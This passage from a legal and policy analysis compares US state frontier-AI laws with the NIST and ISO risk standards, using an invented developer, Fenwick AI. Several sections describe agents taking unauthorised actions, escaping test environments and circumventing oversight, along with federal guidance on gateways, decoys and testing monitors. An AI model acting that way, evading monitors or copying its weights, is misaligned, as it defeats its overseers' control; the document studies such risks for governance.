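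SB 53 kept the written protocol from the previous year's bill but dropped the duty of care. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, calls the bill "very light-touch". According to the analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' disclosures and only requires them to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. Late amendments had renamed the protocols "frontier AI frameworks", removed independent audits that were to begin in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill and praised it for using disclosure requirements instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates".

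New York's legislation changed in a similar way. The first RAISE text used SB 1047's term, "safety and security protocol", and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency requirements and $30 million for repeat violations. The amended Act repealed that text in full and replaced it with California's ten matters, with the stronger verbs and the lower penalties.

### Can a developer decline every standard?

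Suppose Fenwick AI, the invented company whose certificate covered only its commercial API, has grown into a large frontier developer and does not want to use any outside standard. If its framework did not address outside standards, the company would be in breach, because the framework must describe all ten matters. But it might write: "We have reviewed the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. Neither specifies which capabilities are too dangerous to release, so we have written our own procedures. We will review this decision every year."

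The wording of the laws suggests that a reasoned decision not to incorporate a standard would be lawful, at least in California and Illinois, because such a decision is a way of approaching the question. The rules on transparency reports support this reading. A large developer must disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and that extent can be zero. California and Illinois also state that developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match industry best practices in those reports. New York's law omits that statement.

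The drafting history supports the same reading. California's legislators had used "implement" and then "consider" in SB 1047, so they knew how to write a stronger clause than the one in SB 53. This is only moderate evidence, since SB 1047 was a separate bill that never became law. The committee's phrase "whether and how" is about SB 53, but it describes the disclosures in general, not the clause on standards.

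The opposite reading is also reasonable, because a duty to describe *how* a company incorporates standards seems to presuppose that it incorporates some. An attorney general could argue that a flat refusal describes no approach at all, and that the legislature must have meant the first item to achieve more than a yearly statement of disagreement. This argument is strongest in New York, where the company must describe in detail how it "handles" incorporating standards. A bare "Fenwick uses no outside standards" would be risky there, if only because it lacks detail. Fenwick's longer answer would probably survive, particularly if it compared the standards with Fenwick's own procedures point by point. New York's wording has not yet taken effect, so no court has applied it.

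In practice a developer has little reason to refuse to mention any standard, because it can mention one in terms that commit it to almost nothing.

### How a promise to follow a standard becomes binding

All three laws penalise a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. How much the state can enforce depends on how the developer words the commitments in its framework, as these invented examples show.

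| Wording in the framework | What the state could enforce |
|---|---|
| "Our approach is informed by the NIST AI RMF." | Very little; the statement would be false only if the framework had played no real part |
| "We follow the NIST AI RMF." | Uncertain, because NIST lets users select among the outcomes |
| "We conform to ISO/IEC 42001:2023 in developing and releasing every frontier model." | Every requirement of the standard, for every frontier model |
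| "We will hold an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers all frontier model development." | Whether the certificate exists and has that scope |

Suppose Fenwick chooses the third wording. In 2028, when the framework duties of all three states are in force, it rushes out a much more capable model without repeating its risk assessment, even though clause 8 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a new assessment after a significant change. Fenwick still states in its transparency report that it followed its framework in full.

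Fenwick's missing assessment violates state law because of the company's promise. Without that promise, it would be a matter only between Fenwick and its certification body. The false sentence in the transparency report is a second violation.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps penalties at $1 million per violation, depending on severity, so Fenwick would face at most $2 million there for two violations. New York and Illinois could each seek up to $4 million if the second violation counted as a "subsequent" one at the $3 million rate, bringing the maximum total to $10 million. If "subsequent" covers only violations after an earlier judgment, that total falls to $6 million. The laws do not specify how to count violations, so a prosecutor might treat each skipped assessment or each misleading sentence as a separate one.

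A large frontier developer has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so even a $10 million fine would be less than 2 per cent of its sales. The fine would do little to deter a company that expected to gain more than that by releasing its model a month early. Bad publicity and lost customers might well cost it more.

Fenwick's honesty would help it against only one of the two charges. The ban on false statements has an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. If Fenwick's managers reasonably believed that their staff had done the assessment, the sentence in the transparency report would not be a violation. The penalty for failing to comply with the framework has no such exception, so Fenwick could still be liable for not doing the assessment.

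Fenwick would also have no right to fix the problem first. The trade associations that commented on SB 53 asked for companies to have at least 60 days to correct a breach, and complained that the bill could impose a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error", but the legislature did not add a cure period. The law therefore holds a company that promises to conform to ISO/IEC 42001 to a stricter test than an ordinary audit, which allows time to correct minor failures.

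None of the three laws treats certification as proof that a developer has complied with its framework. A valid certificate would be useful evidence for Fenwick, but the attorney general could still try to show that Fenwick had broken a requirement the certification auditors had not sampled. The independent audit that Illinois requires from 2028 may find such failures.

Fenwick could avoid future liability by changing the promise, because none of the laws sets a test that the published justification for a change must pass. Changing it before the release would probably have protected Fenwick, but changing it afterwards would not cure a breach that had already happened.

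Under these rules, a developer that commits precisely to a standard takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids, and gets no legal advantage in return. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer "informed by" a standard to "conform to" it.

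## Do the standards cover catastrophic risk from frontier models?

The standards cover catastrophic risk only in general terms. The NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 apply to any risk from AI, so a developer that used one of them conscientiously would have to consider catastrophes too. But none of the three includes the measures that frontier developers mostly rely on, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards.

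The table below rates the main text of each standard against the ten matters in the state laws. "Required" means the standard contains a "shall" on the subject. "Recommended" covers both "should" and NIST's outcomes, which developers may pick from. "Only implied" means a general provision would cover the subject if the developer chose to apply it. The NIST column excludes the Generative AI Profile.

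| Statutory matter | NIST AI RMF 1.0 | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 23894 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Incorporating standards and best practices | Recommended | Only implied | Only implied |
| 2. Capability thresholds for catastrophic risk | Only implied, through risk tolerance | Only implied, through risk criteria | Only implied, through risk criteria |
| 3. Mitigations based on the assessments | Recommended | Required | Recommended |
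| 4. Review before release or extensive internal use | Recommended | Required, unless the developer justifies excluding the control | Only implied |
| 5. Assessment by third parties | Recommended, with in-house experts as an alternative | Absent | Absent |
| 6. Revisiting and updating the framework | Recommended | Required | Recommended |
| 7. Security of unreleased model weights | Only implied | Only implied | Only implied |
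| 8. Response to critical safety incidents | Recommended | Required, unless the developer justifies excluding the control | Only implied |
| 9. Internal governance | Recommended | Required | Recommended |
| 10. Risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight | Only implied | Only implied | Only implied |

ISO/IEC 42001 requires five of the ten matters in some form: mitigations, review before release, updates, incident response and internal governance. A bank or a hospital would need the same five for its own AI systems. The matters most particular to frontier models (thresholds, weights and internal use) are only implied in every column of the table. The requirements are also weaker than they look, because ISO/IEC 42001 obliges a developer to treat a risk only if it exceeds limits the developer set.

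### Thresholds and the safeguards tied to them

A capability threshold is one kind of risk criterion. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a developer to have risk criteria, but a sentence such as "we do not accept a high likelihood of severe harm" could be enough. To apply that sentence, the developer has to estimate how likely the harm is. A company whose chatbot invents refund policies can estimate this from past complaints. There is no such record for an attack with a new pathogen, so frontier developers instead test how well the model performs tasks that an attacker would need help with. California's legislators assumed developers would use this method. The statute, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), refers to capability thresholds and allows several tiers of them.

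In an introductory passage of *AI RMF 1.0*, NIST advises developers to safely halt both development and deployment when catastrophic risks are "present", until they have the risks under control. Taken literally, this is stricter than any of the three state laws, none of which forbids a release. But the passage is not one of the framework's 72 outcomes, and NIST does not define "catastrophic" or "present", or specify how much control is enough. NIST also concedes that a risk-management framework may not yet be "readily applicable" where nobody has settled how much risk is tolerable, which is still roughly the situation for frontier models.

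*Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for regulating high-risk AI, drew a similar conclusion. It credits NIST with recognising that some AI development could be unacceptably risky. But it objects that companies are free to ignore the framework, that NIST sets no acceptable level of risk, and that the same text has to cover both small, low-impact systems and the most advanced ones. Making the framework compulsory would address only the first objection.

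Under ISO/IEC 42001, a developer chooses a treatment after assessing a risk, whereas under a threshold-based protocol, the developer also decides in advance which safeguards a given level of ability will require. The pressure to be lenient is greatest when an expensive model is finished and competitors are about to release theirs, so a treatment plan written then will probably be weaker than one written a year earlier.

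### Weights, internal use and the decision to release

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the filters and account checks around the commercial service. None of the three standards has a provision specifically about weights. ISO/IEC 42001 would cover them if the developer listed their theft as a risk, and a company certified to ISO/IEC 27001 would probably protect them along with its other valuable information. Neither standard specifies how strong the protection must be. A frontier developer may need to guard against both careless employees and foreign intelligence services, which require very different measures.

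NIST has covered model weights elsewhere. The Generative AI Profile lists them among the things an attack may compromise. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) list a separate publication on secure software development for generative AI and dual-use foundation models, which recommends protecting weights from unauthorised access. A law that named only the AI RMF would not incorporate that publication.

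The three standards fit internal use less well. The state laws cover models that circumvent oversight, whereas the standards mainly deal with systems that fail, drift or fall into the wrong hands. NIST expects someone to have the power to switch off a misbehaving system, and ISO/IEC 42001 has controls on the responsible use of AI inside the organisation. Those controls suit a bank whose staff use a model it has bought, but they don't address an agent that tries to escape its test environment.

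Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga. About half of the cases reached an outside party.

The standards and the statutes differ little on the decision to release a model. The NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the state laws all provide for a review before release, but none of them forbids releasing a model that does badly in that review.

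### Two published comparisons

In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared the 2025 safety protocols of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, which were among the longest established, with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC Guide 51 on safety and the medical device standard ISO 14971. They compared them at each stage of risk management: responsibilities, risk criteria, and the identification, analysis, evaluation and treatment of risks. They chose not to examine ISO/IEC 42001 in detail, so their findings are direct evidence about ISO/IEC 23894 but only indirect evidence about ISO/IEC 42001, the standard that legislators would be most likely to name.

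The protocols and the standards each contained elements that the other lacked. The protocols name particular dangers and the relevant thresholds. Anthropic's protocol linked each threshold to a set of security and deployment measures, and Meta's linked levels of risk to stopping development, withholding a model or releasing it. Some developers run an early test that takes few resources and follow it with a deeper one if the result is worrying. Some also use outside testers and safeguards such as filtering out misuse or releasing a model in stages. Ziosi and colleagues rarely found these tests or safeguards in the standards. Some of the protocols include channels for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly address.

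The standards are better than the protocols on the reasoning that connects a test to a decision. Under ISO/IEC 23894, an organisation should decide how to define and measure likelihood and consequences, and how to treat combinations of risks. The protocols mostly describe a frightening scenario and set a threshold near it, without explaining how a test score translates into a probability of harm or whether the "high" level for cyberattacks is as dangerous as the "high" level for biology. The usual contrast is with aviation, where regulators accept less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

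That comparison makes the standards look slightly better than they are, though. The aviation figure comes from aviation authorities, and neither ISO 31000 nor ISO/IEC 23894 would give an AI developer a similar one.

Another difference is that the protocols typically start from a fixed list of dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, while the standards start from a procedure for finding risks. The procedure covers the sources of risk, the people affected and the limits of what the organisation knows. A developer that followed it properly might notice a danger missing from every protocol. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards for frontier AI combine the two approaches, which implies that no existing standard does.

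SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, quantified the protocols' weaknesses. It started from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, which describes what a good protocol would contain and borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under this framework, a developer first states the greatest probability and severity of harm that it will accept. It then pairs each measure of danger with a measure of protection. For example, if a model reaches a given score on a test of hacking ability, its security must already have reached a matching level; otherwise, the developer pauses.

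*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) turned this model into 65 weighted criteria and scored twelve developers' protocols against them. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A hypothetical developer that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 51 per cent.

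| Area | Median score | Score with every best existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

A legislature could plausibly raise the governance scores by requiring a standard, because good practice exists and most companies have not written it down. On risk analysis, the best practices of all twelve companies combined score only 28 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that risk analysis may need methods that are still in development. Requiring ISO/IEC 42001 would not supply those methods, because the standard leaves the choice of method to the developer.

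SaferAI based its criteria on established risk management, so a protocol written on a different plan was always going to score badly. The scores also record whether a commitment appears in the document, not whether it is any good or whether the company keeps it. A large corporation may have an internal audit department that does not appear in its AI protocol. The study did not score ISO/IEC 42001 on the same 65 criteria, but the standard would presumably score well on governance and close to zero on thresholds and commitments to pause.

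### A model that crosses a biological-weapons threshold

Fenwick AI, the invented company from the earlier examples, is testing its model Fenwick 5. The model crosses the company's own threshold for concern because it gives a person with little training substantial help towards making a biological weapon, beyond what public sources offer. What the company must do next depends on which document it is following.

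Under the NIST AI RMF alone, Fenwick would record the finding, estimate the likelihood and size of the harm, compare the result with its documented risk tolerance and decide whether to go ahead. NIST also advises stopping while catastrophic risks are present. Fenwick's managers could argue that the risk is not "present" until someone has the means to carry out an attack, and nothing in the framework settles that question. Because the framework is voluntary, they could also go ahead without making that argument.

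If Fenwick used only ISO/IEC 23894, it would get better advice on how to analyze risk. The standard advises considering who might misuse the model, using more than one method of analysis, checking whether existing safeguards work, and reassessing the risk after adding new ones. Fenwick could then reduce the risk, avoid it by dropping the release, or accept it. The standard gives no reason to prefer one of these options for biological weapons in particular.

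ISO/IEC 42001 would require a new risk assessment, a treatment plan if the risk is too high, and a manager's approval, as it did for Fenwick 4. But the manager may approve the release the same afternoon, as long as the remaining risk is acceptable under the company's own criteria.

A good threshold-based protocol would leave the manager less discretion. Once the model passed the threshold, Fenwick would have to tighten security around the weights, apply the misuse safeguards it had specified beforehand, test whether they hold, and delay release until they do. Skipping a step it had promised in the protocol would violate the state laws. The protocol would also have required Fenwick to test for this ability. Under the standards alone, the company might never have done so unless its own risk assessment had called for it.

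Real protocols are often vaguer than that. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to drastic steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision. Some protocols measure a model's danger relative to competitors' models, so each release by one company can loosen the limits on the others. Some promise to develop a safeguard later instead of specifying it now. If Fenwick's protocol were written this way, passing the threshold would lead to a meeting, much as it would under ISO/IEC 42001.

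### What a standard could add

Supporters of mandatory standards have a good reply to much of this. Suppose Fenwick adds its safeguards and releases the model. Eight months later, an engineer turns off one of the filters to fix a slow service and forgets to turn it back on. The threshold served its purpose when it led Fenwick to add the safeguards before release. Fenwick now needs the routine controls of ISO/IEC 42001: a named person responsible for the filter, monitoring, an internal audit, and a duty to find out why the failure happened and prevent a recurrence.

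Many protocols lack these governance arrangements. Of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues scored, seven got zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic's described a role resembling a dedicated risk executive. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. ISO/IEC 42001 would require a developer to have risk criteria and apply them consistently, though it would not require a strict limit. An auditor could object if the developer had no criteria.

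A developer can combine the two. Fenwick could write its biological-weapons threshold into the risk criteria of its ISO/IEC 42001 system and list the matching safeguards in its treatment plan. Certification auditors could then check that Fenwick ran the test before release and that the safeguards were in force, which they could not do with a vague criterion about severe harm. But neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the state laws require Fenwick to do this, and a statute that only required certification would not either.

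Because the NIST AI RMF is general, specialists can also write profiles that fill in the details for a particular technology without rewriting the framework. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, does this for developers of large general-purpose models. It keeps NIST's subcategories and adds guidance under them, including on evaluating hazardous capabilities and protecting model weights. For instance, under Map 1.5, where NIST has an organisation document its risk tolerance, the profile adds guidance on setting thresholds for unacceptable risk. A companion document reports a retrospective test of the guidance.

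The Berkeley team has since extended the method to agents in its *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, published in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). The profile argues that guidance centred on models does not adequately cover systems that make decisions and pursue sub-goals by themselves. Dhiman likewise sees a widening gap between such systems and both the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001.

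The Berkeley profiles show that NIST's structure can carry frontier-specific content, but that content has to come from outside the framework itself. A law that ordered developers to follow the NIST AI RMF would not oblige them to consult the Berkeley profile, and NIST's own Generative AI Profile leaves out speculative risks from future systems. The Berkeley team did not think the existing texts were enough either. Its Tech Policy Press article *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* calls for further standards with evaluation procedures and criteria for unacceptable risk. It also calls for governments to make those standards mandatory for foundation model developers, and for regulators with the power to enforce them. This supports requiring a standard, but one that has yet to be written.

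### Is there anything more specific to name?

The most specific federal text so far is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued on 16 October 2026. "Super intelligence" here means AI. ExecutiveGov reports that a recent executive order told agencies to use the new term in official communications. The document lists ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

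They centre on what the agencies call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. According to the National Law Review's account of the document, the AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas the computer system is the victim in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Near-misses are a separate category, so that operators can learn from events that almost became incidents.

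The advice is much more concrete than anything in the three standards. Before a training run, operators should assess the risks, restrict the agent to the access it needs, route its network traffic through a monitored gateway and assume it will find any weakness they leave. They should watch in particular for ways to copy the model's weights, and should bring in independent auditors, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They should also place decoys that reveal when an agent has left its boundaries, and attack their own monitors to test them.

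After an incident, the operator should stop the agent, pause similar ones, preserve the evidence and rebuild the environment from a known clean version. Before restarting, it should check that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. If the incident happened during training, the recovery should avoid reinforcing the behaviour or teaching the model to hide it better. No general management standard contains advice like this for training incidents.

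An auditor could check much of this, including whether network traffic passes through the gateway and whether a log of the replay exists. Other parts are as open to interpretation as anything in the AI RMF. For example, operators should start a run only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, but reckless leaders would readily accept a high risk. The document is also voluntary, and the agencies state that it is not legal or compliance guidance, although the National Law Review expects it to become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably.

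The agencies' guidance covers only actions that a model takes without instruction. Of the topics the state laws list, it mostly addresses internal use and incident response, and it helps somewhat with model weights and outside assessment. It doesn't cover Fenwick's biological-weapons problem, because a customer who asks a model for help with a pathogen has instructed the model. It also excludes cases in which an attacker hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, since the agencies treat those actions as instructed too. The Mitiga executive in TechRadar objects to this second exclusion and to the lack of guidance for outside organisations harmed by escaped agents.

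The practices may soon change. NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response for AI, with one part on cybersecurity incidents and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

The closest federal match for misuse by people is NIST's draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It covers predicting how people might misuse a model, protecting the weights from theft, measuring the danger, managing it before release and watching for misuse afterwards. These steps make up most of what the state laws list, and the guidance would suit Fenwick's case well. NIST circulated a first draft in 2024 and a second in January 2025, but does not appear to have finalised the guidance.

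The Cyber AI Profile also addresses security, by applying NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* describes three parts, which cover securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The draft proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each outcome. The profile is for organisations of every kind that use AI, so it would be useful to a frontier developer but is not tailored to the theft of a model worth billions of dollars.

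NIST prepares early texts called "zero drafts" with public comment, then offers them to standards bodies to save them time. The first topics were testing and the documentation of models and datasets. The joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, which produced ISO/IEC 42001, has been working on standards for testing AI systems, including one on red teaming.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, has published papers on what a safety protocol should contain and began a series of technical reports on the subject in April 2025. It has some standing with the government. The slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, list the Forum's information-sharing work as a separate agenda item. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, records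 what the companies' protocols share, such as set times for evaluations and plans for updates. METR also notes that some protocols differ substantially from the rest, so the common elements do not necessarily reflect a consensus.

| Text | Status | Written in auditable terms? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 incident practices | Published; voluntary | Partly; many technical steps are checkable, but the decision to proceed is not |
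| NIST guidance on misuse risk | Second draft, January 2025 | Partly; an auditor could look for the recommended documents, but there is no fixed limit on risk |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025, with a further draft planned | Partly; it lists outcomes and priorities, not requirements |
| NIST zero drafts | Raw material for standards bodies | Not until a standards body turns them into requirements |
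| ISO/IEC work on testing and red teaming | In progress | Potentially, for any part that becomes a "shall" |
| Frontier Model Forum papers | Published by industry | No; they describe and recommend practices |

The Forum's papers are probably the best candidates for the "industry-consensus best practices" in the state laws. That may be a reason for caution, because the companies that the laws regulate also fund the Forum. Trout and colleagues want a firmer system for agents, in which a specialist body maintains prescriptive standards, as Underwriters Laboratories did for electrical goods, and accredited auditors check compliance. The ordinary ISO process would struggle to produce such standards in time, because a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, and the agents its drafters had in mind would be long out of date by then.

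## Could a legislature lawfully make one of these standards mandatory?

A US state or Congress could probably require large frontier developers to conform to ISO/IEC 42001, if the statute specified one edition. The main threat to such a state law would be a future act of Congress. A mandate to comply with the NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 23894 would be harder to defend in court, because neither contains requirements that a company could clearly break. No court has ruled on an AI law of this kind, so the best guides are older cases about electrical wiring, building codes, weedkiller and telephone subsidies.

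| Ground of challenge | NIST AI RMF 1.0 | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | ISO/IEC 23894:2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation, fixed edition | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk |
| Delegation, later editions included | Uncertain | High risk | High risk |
| Public access | No risk; free | Some risk; sold | Some risk; sold |
| Vagueness | High risk | Low risk | High risk |
| Compelled speech | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk |
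| Federal pre-emption of a state law | No statute yet | No statute yet | No statute yet |

### Delegation to a private committee

State constitutions give lawmaking power to the legislature, and courts have long held that the legislature may not hand that power to a private body. Static incorporation, which adopts one existing edition of a standard, is usually safe because legislators could read what they were voting for. Dynamic incorporation, which also adopts later editions, is riskier.

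In California's best-known case, *Agnew v. City of Culver City* (1956), Justice Vallée held void two clauses of a city wiring ordinance that an electrician named Agnew had challenged. Where neither the city nor the state had set a specific rule, one clause treated conformity with the National Electrical Code, a private text, as prima facie evidence of safe work (sufficient unless rebutted). The other gave the same weight to a label from Underwriters' Laboratories, a private testing body. The code's drafters could change the rules at will, and breaking the ordinance was a crime. Vallée quoted a Kansas court's hypothetical in which owners paid to rewire their buildings and then learned that the association had met in some distant city and revised the code.

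*Agnew* is a concern for safe harbours as well as mandates, because the ordinance only gave the code weight as evidence. Naming a specific edition of the code would have removed the objection about later changes, but perhaps not the judge's other objections.

California's Court of Appeal considered the subject again in *International Assn. of Plumbing etc. Officials v. California Building Stds. Com.* (1997), after a dispute between two private organisations that had jointly published a mechanical code. One of them argued that state law required California to keep using their last joint edition, from 1991. Justice Sparks rejected the argument, partly because it would have given a private group a veto over state rules. He added that the legislature could have adopted a particular model code directly, but only in "an existing version". The court did not strictly need that remark to decide the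 case, but it is the clearest California statement of the rule and is consistent with *Agnew*.

Under Public.Law's copy of California's *Health and Safety Code section 18928*, a state agency that uses a model building code must adopt the newest edition, or propose to, within a year of its publication. The agency can amend the text first. Private experts do most of the drafting, but a public body decides whether each edition becomes law. A frontier AI statute could follow this approach by requiring the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 42001 and letting an agency approve later editions after public comment.

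Supporters of automatic updating have one helpful precedent. California voters decided in 1986 that the state's list of carcinogens should include substances that the International Agency for Research on Cancer identifies. Monsanto sued when the state proposed to list the weedkiller glyphosate on that basis. In *Monsanto Co. v. Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment*, the California Court of Appeal found no unlawful delegation. The voters had set the basic policy of warning people about carcinogens and had left a question of fact to an outside body. California's Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2018, according to the NRDC's *California Supreme Court Denies Hearing for Monsanto Challenge to Prop 65*.

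A new edition of ISO/IEC 42001 would be harder to defend because it would change what companies have to do, whereas the cancer agency decides whether a chemical belongs in a category that voters had already defined. Governments also run the cancer agency, while ISO is a private organisation. A defender could reply that ISO's committees write for a world market, not at California's request. Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about a list of drugs in 1953, but in the Monsanto case the California court refused to treat an outside body's independence as enough by itself.

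NIST is a public agency, so a statute that adopted future editions of the AI RMF would give federal officials, rather than private people, control over state law. For example, the White House instructed NIST in 2025 to cut subjects from the AI RMF, and under such a statute those cuts would change California's law once NIST made them. Older California cases left open whether a statute can adopt another government's future laws. A legislature could avoid the question by naming version 1.0.

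### New York, Illinois and the federal rule

An unusual provision of New York's constitution, Article III, section 16, bars an act from making "any existing law" part of itself without inserting that law's text. It was meant to stop legislators from passing provisions they had never seen. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST AI RMF is a law, so the section's wording probably doesn't cover them. A challenger would have to rely on the section's purpose, which does fit ISO/IEC 42001, a private standard that most legislators have not bought.

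The standard example of a law failing under this section comes from *Darweger v. Staats*, a Depression-era decision that struck down a state law making it a crime to violate federal codes of fair competition. Industry groups had drafted many of those codes, but the codes had federal legal force, which ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. *Town of Islip v. Cuomo* describes that history and involved a closer question, about a statute that used the zones in an existing groundwater plan. The court did not decide whether a revision to the plan could automatically become law, because nobody had revised it. A New York statute that adopted only the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 42001 would therefore be reasonably safe, but one that adopted the standard "as amended" would invite a legal challenge.

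Illinois courts also look at how much the legislature has decided for itself. In *Stofer v. Motor Vehicle Casualty Co.* (1977), the state's Supreme Court asked whether a statute identified whom an agency could regulate, the harm it should prevent and the means it could use. The Illinois Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies adopt the standards of a "nationally recognized" organisation by reference, but the rule must exclude later editions and the public must be able to get copies. These limits don't bind the General Assembly, but they suggest that an Illinois court would find it normal for a clause to adopt a fixed, publicly available edition of a standard.

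For Congress, the leading recent authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), about a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. A private company helped the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) calculate how much carriers must pay into the fund. The challengers argued that Congress had given away its power to the FCC, and the FCC its own power to the company. The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. It found that Congress had supplied an "intelligible principle" by making clear the policy the FCC should pursue and the limits on its authority. It also found that the company only made recommendations, which the FCC could revise before approving them.

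Congress could therefore adopt a fixed edition of any of the three standards, or tell an agency to decide which standards should bind developers. Ordering developers to follow whatever ISO published next would be legally riskier, because ISO is not subordinate to any federal agency. The Court contrasted two coal cases from the 1930s and 1940s. It had struck down a law that let some producers set rules for their competitors, but upheld one that let producers propose prices and left the decision to a public agency.

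*Incorporation by reference*, from the federal workplace safety agency OSHA, lists dozens of private standards that have the force of law, each by edition. To enforce a different edition, OSHA must publish a notice in the Federal Register, and the text must be available to the public. The method is legally clear, but it has left some very old texts in force, including a crane code first issued in 1943 and boiler codes from 1949 onwards. Old standards are tolerable for boilers, which change slowly, but frontier models change too quickly for them.

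### Could New York's regulator name a standard?

Article III, section 16 limits the legislature, not agencies, so it would not prevent the office that implements New York's RAISE Act from referring to ISO/IEC 42001 in its rules. How much power the Act gives the office is harder to determine.

Section 1429 lets the office make rules to implement the Act and to ask developers for more information, whereas an order to conform to ISO/IEC 42001 would add a new duty. Another section of the text published by the New York State Senate, like California's law, lets the office designate federal rules or guidance that developers may follow instead of the state's own when reporting incidents. A court would probably infer that the legislature chose to give the office power over outside standards only for incident reporting, which makes a mandate to follow the ISO standard harder to defend.

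New York's main case on agency overreach supports the same conclusion. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the Court of Appeals struck down a health agency's indoor smoking rules because the agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. The court noted, among other things, that the agency had written the rules without legislative guidance after legislators had failed to agree. The RAISE Act gives the office more guidance than the health agency had, but the legislature considered stricter duties in 2025 and replaced them with a duty to describe. The office could reasonably name ISO/IEC 42001 in a question to developers, but it probably could not order them to conform to it.

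### A law that people must buy

Works of the federal government have no copyright in the United States, so a legislature could copy the whole NIST AI RMF into a bill. ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 are copyrighted and sold, so requiring them by law raises the questions of whether the public can read the law and whether ISO can stop others from publishing it.

California has used this arrangement for decades. As Sparks explained in the mechanical code case, model codes usually belong to the organisations that write them, so the state adopts them by reference unless it reaches a publication agreement. Builders then need both the private code and the state's own book. Nobody in that case argued that copyright made the system unlawful.

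The most important ruling on publication is *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org*, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. decided in 2023. Three standards organisations had sued Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit, for posting standards that governments had incorporated into law. The court held that non-commercial posting of the incorporated standards was fair use, a defence to copyright infringement. The court reasoned that the non-profit was helping people learn what the law was, that it needed the full text because all of it had legal effect, and that the organisations could not show that years of posting had seriously hurt their sales. The ruling left their copyright in place and did not cover standards that no law had incorporated.

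A federal court in Pennsylvania went further in 2024, when it refused a preliminary injunction against UpCodes, a for-profit company that posts building codes. The Fifth Circuit had held in *Veeck* (2002) that a model code enters the public domain once a government enacts it. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, was more protective of copyright in 1997. It let the American Medical Association keep the copyright in billing codes that the federal government required, although the association lost on other grounds.

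If California made ISO/IEC 42001 mandatory, the law would not be invalid just because ISO sells the text, and a non-profit that posted the standard would have a good fair-use defence. Large frontier developers can easily afford a copy, but journalists, employees and voters would have a stronger complaint, because they could not check whether a company was obeying the law without paying to read the standard. The simplest remedy is to negotiate free read-only access before the law takes effect. The American National Standards Institute already offers this online for some standards in federal rules.

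### Would a company know when it had broken the law?

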